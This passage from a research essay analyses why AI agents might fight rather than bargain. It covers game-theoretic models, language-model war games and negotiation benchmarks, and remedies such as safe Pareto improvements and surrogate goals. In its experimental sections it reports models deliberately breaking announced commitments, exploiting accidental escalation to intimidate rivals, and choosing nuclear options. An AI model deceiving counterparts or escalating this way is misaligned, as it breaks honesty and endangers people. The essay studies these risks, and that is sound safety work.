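Suppose there is a 20% chance that Alice has a secret weapon, which would raise her chance of winning to 95%. With the weapon, she would refuse anything below 80. Bob could offer her 80 and keep 20 for certain. If he offers 45 instead, he keeps 55 as long as she has no secret weapon. If she does have it, they fight, and he can expect 5 − 15 = −10. The low offer is worth 42 to him on average, so he makes it and accepts a 20% risk of war.

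Bob hasn't made a mistake, because he knows the odds exactly and the low offer is his better choice unless the chance that Alice is armed is above about 54%. Alice could prevent the war by proving that she has the weapon, but showing it to Bob might help him build a defence. Just telling him wouldn't work, because she would say the same if she were bluffing.

Goldstein expects this to be a serious problem between AI systems and humans. AI capabilities are hard to measure, people can't easily interpret how the systems work, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same information. AI is also easier to hide than a nuclear weapon. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* points out that a country may not know whether a rival's AI is already inside its radar or communications systems.

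Greater capability would probably reduce the problem of private information but not remove it. More capable agents should be better at inspecting each other. For example, two agents might give their secrets to a program they both trust, which would simulate a war between them and report only the odds. But they would also be better at hiding things, and they might keep inventing weapons that nobody has seen in use.

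#### Inability to commit

Suppose instead that Alice has no secrets but is getting stronger. She would win a war with probability 0.6 this year and 0.9 next year. By next year Bob could expect only 10 − 15 = −5 from fighting, so he would have to accept even an offer of nothing. Alice would gladly promise him a permanent share of 30 in return for peace. But if she can't commit to that promise, Bob does better by fighting now, when he can expect 25, than by waiting.

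Goldstein thinks such shifts in power are especially likely with AI, because its abilities can improve suddenly and AI systems may be able to improve themselves. But AI agents may be able to make promises that humans can't. DiGiovanni suggests that an agent could hand its decisions to a subagent bound by instructions that others can audit.

Language models can already do a simple version of this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. This lets a program limit its cooperation to programs that will cooperate in return. The best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such code.

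A short program is much easier to check than a large neural network, and an agent might show one program and run another. Still, greater capability would probably do more to remove this cause than the other four. The most dangerous period may come earlier, if agents become able to destroy each other before they can verify each other's promises.

#### Incompatible commitments

The ability to make binding commitments also creates a new way for bargaining to fail. In an example from DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can see what the other has done, and neither successor can then back down.

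Example payoffs help explain why either AI would take that risk. Suppose the resource is worth 100, and the AIs split it evenly if neither locks in a demand. If only one does, it gets 60 and the other accepts 40. If both do, they fight and each loses 50.

| | Other AI holds back | Other AI locks in 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 50 | 40 |
| Lock in 60% | 60 | −50 |

By locking in rather than holding back, an AI gains 10 if the other AI holds back and loses 90 if the other AI also locks in. Locking in is therefore the better choice if the chance that the other AI has locked in is below 10%. In the equilibrium where both follow the same strategy, each locks in 10% of the time, so both lock in and fight in 1% of disputes.

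A more destructive war would make the agents more careful. If fighting left each agent at −950, each would lock in only 1% of the time, and they would fight in one of every 10,000 disputes. Each fight would do 19 times as much damage, but fights would be 100 times rarer, so the expected conflict loss would fall by about four fifths. This is a good argument for optimism because it suggests the worst wars could be rare enough to matter less than milder ones.

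But the argument assumes that the AIs predict each other accurately. If each thinks there is a 5% chance that the other has locked in, and acts on that estimate, both lock in and are certain to fight. DiGiovanni deliberately models bargaining without assuming that agents have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments or reach an equilibrium.

Waiting to see what the other AI does may not avoid the problem, because an AI that checks first is probably willing to adjust, which gives the other a reason to demand more from it. Promising to lower one's demand if the two turn out to be incompatible creates the same incentive. In DiGiovanni's model, an agent may even close the channel through which it would learn about the other's commitments, to show that an early demand won't influence it. If both agents do this, neither will know in advance whether their demands are incompatible.

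Two AIs that reasoned in exactly the same way could avoid fighting. Each could assume that the other would make the same choice, and an even split is better for both than a fight. But two very capable agents could notice different evidence or model the situation differently, so neither can be sure that the other's reasoning matches its own.

Faster verification would shorten the dangerous delay. But less capable agents often can't make irrevocable commitments, so the problem may first appear as agents become more capable and be solved only as they improve further. DiGiovanni mainly worries that early AIs, or the people directing them, will hastily make crude commitments that rule out better arrangements later.

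#### Misread actions

Agents can also fight by mistake. Suppose a fault in Alice's software cuts off Bob's electricity. Bob takes it for an attack and retaliates, and Alice, who doesn't know about the fault, thinks he attacked first.

Payne built accidents like this into his simulated nuclear crises. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident. This happened at least once in 86% of games. Some models decided to exploit their own accidents, reasoning that the rival would now think them reckless and be easier to intimidate.

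Agents can misunderstand announcements as well as actions. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three leading models announce what they would do before each move in six repeated games. Some models treated these announcements as binding, while others treated them as non-binding. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. Much of the deception was deliberate. In the conditions with the most deception, models had already privately planned to break more than 90% of the announcements they broke.

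Better sensors, shared records and direct communication should make honest mistakes rarer. But agents that react in milliseconds leave little time to check whether an attack was intended. Goldstein adds that human enemies often limit wars by respecting obvious lines, such as borders or the difference between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no territory or civilians of their own, which would make it harder for either side to recognise that the other was holding back.

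#### Preferences for harming others

Some agents might want their opponent to lose. Suppose Alice and Bob each value the other's losses half as much as their own gains. Alice now insists on at least 55, because a smaller share would leave Bob too well off, and Bob won't let her have more than 65. The range of acceptable deals has shrunk from 30 to 10, so a smaller misunderstanding is enough to cause a war. If each cared more about the other's losses than about their own gains, no deal would be acceptable to both.

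If only Alice is spiteful, a deal is still possible. She can leave Bob with 25, which is what he would expect from a war, and keep the 30 that fighting would have wasted. An agent that wants others to suffer, rather than just to have less, may be much harder to satisfy.

Capability doesn't remove this cause of conflict, because an agent can be very good at getting what it wants and still want something terrible. How common such preferences become depends on how developers train AI systems and on whether competition rewards agents that make their rivals worse off.

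### When only other people lose

In all these examples, Alice and Bob would have preferred to avoid war. Suppose instead that they fight over an island using drones that neither of them values. The islanders lose everything, but Alice and Bob lose nothing. The bargaining range then shrinks to a single point, the split that matches their odds of winning, and that split leaves neither agent better off than war would.

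If two agents lose nothing by fighting, they have no reason to negotiate, even if they are perfect negotiators, because no agreement could make them both better off. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* cites work by the economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli, who give two conditions for war between rational actors: the losses from fighting aren't overwhelmingly high, and the parties can't reach an enforceable agreement that benefits them both.

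Something similar can happen inside a single agent. A state or a large AI system may have many parts, and the part that decides to fight might take most of the spoils while the others bear most of the losses.

Greater capability could make this kind of conflict more likely by making AI agents less dependent on the farmland, cities and clean air that people need. Agents that served people faithfully would still treat damage to these things as a loss to themselves. Preventing such conflict therefore depends more on what agents value than on how well they cooperate, and people could still die in wars between AI systems even if the super-cooperative hypothesis is true.

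### How language models behave in tests

#### Simulated crises

The first war games with language models are now mainly of historical interest. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that in 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that every model they tested tended to escalate at first, and that most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. Payne's 21 games were much longer and more detailed. They lasted 329 turns in all, and both sides chose their actions at the same time.

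At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games. When a model made a nuclear signal, threat or attack, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. Credible threats didn't reliably prevent escalation either. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 generally treated each other's threats as credible, but they had still used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and their game was over by the seventh.

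GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. With a deadline, its win rate rose from zero to 75%. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models single questions instead of running long games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, which the researchers varied to make 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

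The models chose a nuclear option between 8% and 23% of the time, and that option was nearly always a threat. Gemini 3.1 Pro used nuclear weapons most often, but in only 1.9% of its answers. It was also the model that most often chose not to escalate at all.

These results look much more reassuring than Payne's, but some of the difference comes from the number of choices in each game. An average game in Payne's study involved about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 1.9% chance of being a nuclear attack, about 45% of games would include at least one. The rest of the difference probably comes from facing an opponent that also escalates, and from the different models and scenarios.

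Jensen and colleagues also found that a model often changed its answer when they asked again. The five answers to an escalation prompt all agreed only 43% of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and adding sentences about threats to the state's survival and possible nuclear strikes raised the rate for three models. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English.

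#### Bargaining

Language models do much better at business deals. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer who knew how much demand there would be for a product and a seller who didn't. The nine models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and, ignoring delay, captured 95.4% of the possible surplus.

Stronger models did better still, with the top tier capturing 98.9% of the surplus, compared with 91% for the weakest tier. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, and the strongest never did. But the models took about three rounds on average, when ideal bargainers would have needed 1.25. If value is lost over time at the rates Liang and Xu assumed, this delay wasted between 21% and 34% of the surplus.

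Agents in other tests also found it easier to reach a deal than to reach a good one. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), no model came close to an efficient deal in more than 21% of 160 tasks. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), agents that reached a deal at least 97% of the time scored only 0.52 to 0.69 on a measure of how much surplus they captured. None of the leading models formed a more accurate picture of its counterpart over ten rounds, which weakens the hope that talking will solve the problem of private information.

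None of these bargaining tests lets agents attack each other, so they are better evidence about missed or wasteful deals than about war.

#### Shared resources and social dilemmas

Better reasoning doesn't necessarily make models more cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested them in public goods games, in which everyone benefits from contributions to a common pool but each player does better by keeping its own money. Ordinary language models cooperated about as well as people, but models trained to reason at length before answering often took the benefits without contributing.

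*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that six recent models, with or without such reasoning, consistently refused to cooperate in four social dilemmas when they played only once. In most of these games, that is what game theory recommends to a selfish player. The paper also tested versions in which players could meet repeatedly, see each other's records, delegate their choice to a mediator, or sign contracts that paid one player for cooperating.

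Contracts and mediators worked best. Cooperation through repeated play fell sharply when the models kept meeting new partners. These rule changes produced even more cooperation when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which more successful strategies spread. This supports a modest version of the super-cooperative hypothesis, in which selfish agents use good institutions well once they have them. It is less clear whether they would build such institutions themselves. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), models that had to negotiate their own contracts performed poorly when their positions were unequal.

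#### Lessons for more capable agents

These experiments can refute the idea that fluent, knowledgeable agents will automatically avoid conflict, but researchers can't use them to estimate how often future AI systems would go to war. A model that changes its answer when someone repeats the question has no settled policy to extrapolate from, and a model told to act as a national leader may be imitating the leaders in its training data.

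Trends are more useful than the rates themselves. If stronger models waste less surplus under the same rules, as in Liang and Xu's study, it is reasonable to expect even stronger models to do well at similar tasks. But the most worrying causes of conflict between advanced agents, such as irrevocable commitments by successors, hardly arise in these tests. DiGiovanni plans to test how current models handle such commitments, but says it is unclear how well the evidence will transfer to future AIs.

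### Whether fights and missed deals become rarer together

The asymmetry claim depends on p/q, the ratio of fights to peaceful missed deals. Trust, good information and credible promises help prevent both, so agents that are bad at one are likely to be bad at the other. Let m be the chance that two agents fail to agree, and h the chance that a failure turns into a fight. Then p = mh and q = m(1 − h), so

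p/q = h/(1 − h).

The ratio of fights to peacefully missed deals doesn't depend on the overall failure rate, m. Suppose agents fail to settle 20% of disputes and fight in a tenth of those cases. They then fight in 2% of disputes and peacefully miss a deal in 18%, a ratio of 1/9. If they become much better at negotiating and fail only 1% of the time, but still fight in a tenth of those cases, the figures fall to 0.1% and 0.9% and the ratio is still 1/9.

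Evidence that AI agents are bad at cooperating doesn't by itself support the asymmetry claim, because it raises the expected losses from both conflict and missed deals. Similarly, the super-cooperative hypothesis would make both problems smaller without making conflict the less important one. At a ratio of 1/9, a war that destroyed everything would be the bigger problem for agents who gain 5% from trade, whose break-even ratio is 1/19. Missed deals would be the bigger problem for the deep ecologists and animal welfarists, whose break-even ratio is 1/5.

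The claim depends on whether h, the chance that a failure turns violent, changes as agents become more capable. It might rise because more skilled agents first eliminate the failures that end peacefully. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 disputes, 180 fail through clumsy haggling and end peacefully. Another 20 fail because of incompatible commitments, and half of those end in fights. That makes 10 fights and 190 missed deals, a ratio of 1/19. If better negotiators eliminate 95% of the haggling failures but none of the others, 10 fights and 19 missed deals remain, and the ratio rises to about 1/2.

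On the other hand, agents have more reason to prevent a disastrous war than a disappointing negotiation. Agreeing to walk away if talks fail is also simpler than agreeing on how to divide everything. If all 10 fights in the example were instead talks that failed peacefully, the ratio would fall to zero even if the agents got no better at making deals.

Cobben and colleagues' games allow a rough comparison of the two kinds of failure. A crash in Chicken is a conflict loss, while failing to cooperate in Stag Hunt is mostly a forgone gain. The table shows how often five of their 15 models failed to reach the outcome with the highest total payoff.

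| Model | Missed in Chicken | Missed in Stag Hunt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 69% | 0.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 8% | 30% | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 15% | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29% | 21% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 64% | 15% | 4.3 |

Of the 15 models, four of the smaller ones had a ratio of at least 0.9, and the other eleven had ratios of about 0.8 or less. This suggests that as models get stronger, their ability to avoid crashes improves faster than their ability to secure joint gains. The evidence is weak because a miss in Chicken isn't always a crash, and because another language model, GPT-5.1, wrote the scenarios and set their payoffs. GPT-5.2's ratio is also low largely because it did poorly in Stag Hunt, so it doesn't show that the model cooperates well.

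The crisis and bargaining experiments, by contrast, suggest that models that close nearly every business deal may still refuse any concession in a simulated nuclear crisis. If future agents keep this pattern, missed business deals could become very rare while dangerous confrontations stayed almost as common as before. Developers can give agents plenty of practice and quick feedback in commercial bargaining, but they cannot safely train them on real wars.

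When agents don't mind fighting, better negotiating skills could lower q to zero without changing the probability of war. Two AI systems might never miss an agreement worth making, and still fight over the island because only its inhabitants would lose.

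## When preventing conflict costs cooperative gains

The asymmetry claim matters for a decision only if preventing conflict means forgoing some gains from cooperation. Suppose Alice and Bob could install cheap sensors that show each whether the other is keeping its promises. They would have less reason to attack each other and could also trade on credit. Someone who cared only about conflict losses and someone who cared only about forgone gains would both install the sensors.

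Other measures reduce conflict but leave gains unchanged, or lower them.

| Measure | Why there is less conflict | What happens to the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors that show whether each side keeps its promises | Neither side attacks out of suspicion | They rise, because both can rely on contracts |
| A simulated war in place of a real one | The loser gives up the territory without a fight | They stay the same, because the agents make no further deals |
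| A single power that controls everything | No rival is left to fight | They fall, because no independent partner is left to trade with |

The Center on Long-Term Risk suggested in its 2020 agenda that a single dominant power would make conflict less likely, at least once established, though the Center doubted that the full analysis would be so simple. But a single power would also rule out deals between groups with different values, and such deals could bring some of the largest gains. Whether the lower risk of conflict is worth losing those deals depends on how the losses from conflict compare with the forgone gains.

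### Commitments that support both contracts and threats

Preventing conflict is most directly at odds with preserving gains from cooperation when it comes to credible commitment. In the earlier example, Alice could make her threat to destroy Bob's money believable by putting up $600 that she would lose if she backed down. The same deposit could support a promise to deliver goods that Bob had paid for. A program that holds the money and returns it only if Alice keeps her word works equally well for threats and promises.

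Human laws enforce contracts, but as the Center's 2020 agenda points out, someone who makes a threat typically can't have the law jail them for failing to carry it out. The agenda asks how much would change if people could commit to anything they liked.

AI agents may come closer to that. DiGiovanni suggests that they might verify each other's commitments with interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings. These tools could verify threats as easily as promises. Transparency in general can both prevent and encourage dangerous commitments. A country that watches its rival closely may spot a doomsday device before the rival finishes it. But in a game of Chicken, throwing away your steering wheel helps you only if the other driver sees you do it.

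A law that reliably prevented the worst threats while still allowing contracts would help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that groups with different values would agree on one. Threats can be hard to tell from ordinary bargaining, as in the example of Bob's electricity. Groups also disagree about what counts as harm. If Alice sees nothing wrong with mistreating animals, a law against threatening to do so would restrict her without benefiting her, unless it also protected something she cared about.

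Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that people should try hard to prevent value-destroying threats, even if that means giving something up. How much is worth giving up depends on how common the threats are and how many good deals prevention would block.

### When a ban is worth its cost

Suppose regulators could ban a device that lets agents make unbreakable commitments. In 40% of dealings between agents, the device makes possible a trade worth 5, so a ban would lose 2 per dealing on average. Agents also sometimes use the device to make threats. One threat in ten fails, and carrying it out does 1,000 of damage, so each threat does 100 of damage on average. The ban is worthwhile if agents make threats in more than 2% of dealings.

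At that rate, agents carry out one threat for every 200 trades that the device makes possible. This is the break-even ratio G/L again, with a gain of 5 and a loss of 1,000. If agents carried out threats any less often, the ban would do more harm than good, even though one executed threat does 200 times as much damage as one missed trade.

The threshold depends heavily on the details.

| Assumption | Threat rate above which a ban is worthwhile |
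|---|---|
| Original example | 2% |
| Each executed threat does 10,000 of damage | 0.2% |
| Half of all threats come from agents who ignore the ban | 4% |
| In one dealing in 1,000, the device also prevents a war that would destroy 1,000 | 3% |
| A narrower ban stops 90% of threats but only 10% of trades | 0.2% |

A rising power might prevent a war by using the device to promise restraint to a weaker one, so a total ban could cause some conflicts as well as block trades. The narrower ban looks much better. In this example, being able to tell threats from trades lowers the threshold about as much as a tenfold increase in damage does.

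DiGiovanni also favours a selective approach, which aims to develop cooperative commitments faster than dangerous ones. For example, the cooperative commitment "I'll cooperate if and only if you have committed to do the same" is much safer than an unconditional demand for 60% of a resource.

Regulators could also ban binding commitments until AI systems and their owners understood the consequences better. This would prevent some hasty demands, but it would also block deals that depend on both sides being uncertain about the future, like the power-sharing deal in Forethought's example. Temporarily banning only unconditional demands would lose much less of the gain from cooperation than banning every binding agreement.

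### Making failed talks less harmful

Safe Pareto improvements avoid much of this trade-off. They leave agents free to bargain as hard as before but change what happens when they fail to agree. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with an example in which two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each government appoints a commission to decide whether to send an army to demand the desert. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

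| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both governments demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. They could avoid this by agreeing to hold back, in which case each would get 1. But if each expects the other to give way, each expects to get 2 without an agreement and has no reason to sign. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* adds that each side might claim to expect this even if it didn't, to get a better deal.

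Instead, the two governments can change their commissions' instructions:

1. Each government tells its commission to send only an unarmed leader. If both leaders demand the desert, there is no war and each country gets 1.
2. Each government tells its commission to treat two conflicting demands as if they were as bad as war, perhaps by tying the commission's pay to the original payoffs.
3. Each instruction applies only if the other government gives the same one. Otherwise, one country could send an army against an unarmed leader.

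The commissions now face the same incentives as before, so they should make the same demands. The only difference for the countries is that a payoff of −3 each becomes 1 each. Both governments are at least as well off as before whatever the commissions decide, and neither has to predict the decision.

For example, suppose each commission would demand the desert a quarter of the time, so that both would demand it in one case in 16. Each country's expected payoff is 0.75 without the new instructions and 1 with them, and each still gets the whole desert just as often.

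The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse for them whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if only the labels differ. These are modest assumptions about skilled negotiators. Ensuring that the commissions care about their instructions is harder, since they might behave differently if they expected to escape the penalty for conflicting demands.

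#### Improvements that also raise gains

Some safe Pareto improvements also increase the gains from cooperation. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* gives a version of Chicken in which the second player can also concede. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second player nothing. The second player would normally never concede, because swerving always gives them more.

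But 8 is also the largest total available, so the players can use it if they can pay each other. They agree to write down "dare" or "swerve" first, and then to carry out the outcome they have arranged for that pair of choices. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays 3 in compensation.

| Choices on paper | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
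|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so the players have the same strategic reasons to dare or swerve as before. The peaceful outcomes improve along with the crash. If both write "dare", they still crash 5 times in 12 and swerve the other 7 times, for an average payoff of −2. Making that outcome completely harmless would give them more reason to dare.

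Payments between players made such improvements much more common in randomly generated games. If the players can also sell an outside investor a contract that pays out according to their choices, an improvement exists in almost any game where the total payoff isn't fixed.

### How a surrogate goal changes a threat

In the earlier button example, Alice demanded $1,000 from Bob and threatened to spend $500 to destroy his $10,000. Suppose Bob gives his AI agent a surrogate goal, so that it treats a threat to burn $500 exactly like a threat to press the button.

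| Outcome | Threat to press the button | Threat to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's agent pays | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 |
| Bob's agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat | Alice $9,500, Bob $0 | Alice $9,500, Bob $10,000 |

If the agent refuses 10% of the time, the surrogate goal reduces Bob's expected loss from $1,900 to $900 and leaves Alice's expected gain at $850. It doesn't protect Bob from extortion, but it removes the $10,000 loss when extortion fails.

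Alice has no reason yet to prefer the harmless threat. DiGiovanni suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal, so that Alice could burn slightly less than $500 and be just as likely to get her $1,000. She must also believe that the agent really cares about the surrogate goal. If she isn't sure, letting her burn even less might compensate her for the risk.

Oesterheld and colleagues note that a surrogate goal has two advantages over other ways to deal with threats. It doesn't make Alice worse off, as a commitment never to give in would. It also doesn't require Bob to estimate what Alice could have extracted from him, as an offer to pay her to leave him alone would.

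But a badly designed surrogate goal could make an agent forgo gains in ordinary business. Bob's agent might, for example, turn down a profitable deal because someone elsewhere might burn some cash. Oesterheld and colleagues tested for side effects like this. The method with separate prompts worked best, because the model responded as usual to anything it didn't recognise as a surrogate threat. Fine-tuning and simple instructions caused strong unwanted effects in some models and tests.

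### Whether each agent would take part

An improvement that makes everyone better off is useless if one agent refuses to join. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) asked when each agent would choose to take part out of self-interest. In their setting, each agent submits a program that can read the other's program before acting.

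In one example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting for Alice and Bob. Slot 1 is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, slot 2 is worth 1 to Alice and 3 to Bob, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting, and Alice and Bob each get 0. Each assistant could add a fallback to its program, such as "if our demands clash and you have this fallback too, we meet in slot 3".

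The assistants might still want different fallbacks. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other program. The programs then choose from the outcomes that appear in both sets. Alice can include outcomes that give Bob no more than he could have got by giving in completely, so he gains nothing by holding out for one of them.

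DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, each player does at least as well by adding such outcomes. If both do so, each is guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it could get from any efficient deal (one with no Pareto improvement left). In the scheduling example, each player is guaranteed at least 1.

The guarantee does much more to prevent conflict losses than to secure gains. In the earlier Costly War game over a territory worth 100, a country that surrendered the whole territory would get 0, so each country is guaranteed only 0. This rules out the war, but the countries could still forgo the entire surplus of 100. The guarantee can't be any higher in general, because under some beliefs neither player wants to offer a better fallback. It also does little to protect an agent for which surrender would itself be a catastrophe.

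The result needs several assumptions:

- The players know each other's payoffs, can read each other's programs exactly, and can't break their commitments.
- They choose their programs independently, so neither can commit first to influence the other.
- Neither expects the other to respond to a fallback by bargaining harder.
- If two programs have the same expected payoff, a player chooses the one that leaves more room to renegotiate.

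In the 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni says that unpublished work suggests the core argument may not need independent choices. But the published version also has a flaw. It offers the fallback unconditionally, so the other player has little to lose by bargaining harder. Withdrawing the offer from anyone who bargains harder seems to fix this, but DiGiovanni has not yet confirmed it formally.

### Why an agent might opt out

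In 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk listed three obstacles to individual agents taking part: the incentive to make higher demands, the wish to signal aggressiveness, and disagreement over which improvement to choose. It thinks each can be overcome under some conditions.

#### Higher demands

Agents may demand more when failed talks can't lead to war, just as people may take more risks when they have insurance. In the earlier example, two AIs could each lock in a demand for 60 out of 100, and each ended up at −50 if both did. Suppose they now agree that if both lock in their demands, they will walk away with 0 each instead of fighting.

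| If both lock in 60 | Chance that each locks in | Chance that talks fail | Average conflict loss | Average forgone gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They fight | 10% | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| They walk away, and demand as before | 10% | 1% | 0 | 1 |
| They walk away, and adjust their demands | 20% | 4% | 0 | 4 |

If the AIs adjust their demands to the milder outcome, talks fail four times as often. The agreement removes the conflict loss, but the total loss rises from 2 to 4 because the AIs forgo more gains from cooperation. In this case, preventing conflict leads to a worse result unless conflict losses count more than three times as heavily as forgone gains.

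Safe Pareto improvements are meant to avoid this by keeping demands fixed. DiGiovanni expects agents to take part in one only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more, but it is unclear how strict this condition should be. An agent might demand 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part, but it would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the counterpart would refuse. The counterpart's actual choice doesn't affect the demand, but the prospect that failed bargaining would do less harm has still raised it.

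#### Looking aggressive

Bob might refuse a milder fallback to make Alice think he is ready to fight. If she usually demands less from agents who seem ready to fight, refusing could benefit him. Alice could respond to his actual bargaining strategy instead, but DiGiovanni notes that agents may avoid using such detailed information because they fear exploitation. They might rely on cruder signs, such as whether the other side uses safe Pareto improvements at all.

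#### Choosing between improvements

Alice and Bob might both want to replace war with a lottery but disagree about what the odds should be. If each insists on a different lottery, they could still end up at war. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this with sets of acceptable outcomes, which let the agents avoid the worst outcomes without agreeing on the best one.

#### Closing off the option

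Early decisions could also prevent agents from using these improvements later. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war killed all the humans who could approve a change, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. A narrow exception might solve this, though developers would have to ensure a misaligned system couldn't abuse it.

Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments. An agent with no stake in the threats it will face may set its demands too high. A temporary ban on all commitments might therefore delay some measures that would make later commitments safer.

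### Whether preventing only catastrophe is easier

Measures that don't interfere with each other may still compete for researchers' time. The result on renegotiating programs gives some support to the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2021 argument that preventing only catastrophic conflict should be easier than also securing every gain from cooperation. Two agents can rule out the worst wars without agreeing on a fair split, but to secure the full surplus they must settle on an efficient deal.

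The Center had doubts about this argument too. General work may be the best way to prevent conflict. For example, the same sensors help Alice and Bob both trade and keep the peace. Preventing conflict between misaligned systems may also be hard, because they may not want to use safe Pareto improvements. Agents strongly motivated to find good deals, meanwhile, might work out how to bargain well on their own.

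The Center on Long-Term Risk gave three reasons not to leave the whole problem to more capable AI systems: alignment might fail before such systems could help, early aligned systems would already have to bargain over the design of their successors, and competition might leave little time. These are good reasons to study bargaining early, but they apply to missed deals as well as to wars.

The larger expected conflict losses are relative to expected forgone gains, the less effective work aimed only at conflict has to be to beat general work on cooperation. Suppose a year of work aimed only at conflict would remove 10% of expected conflict losses, while a year of general work would remove 5% of both conflict losses and forgone gains. The narrow work would then be better only if expected conflict losses were larger than expected forgone gains, which is the asymmetry claim. If the narrow work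 removed only 6% of conflict losses, those losses would have to be more than five times as large as the forgone gains. If it removed 20%, they would have to be more than a third as large.

The Center didn't estimate these percentages in 2021. It thought the narrow approach was worth trying partly because few people had explored it, so even early research could reveal a lot about how well it would work.
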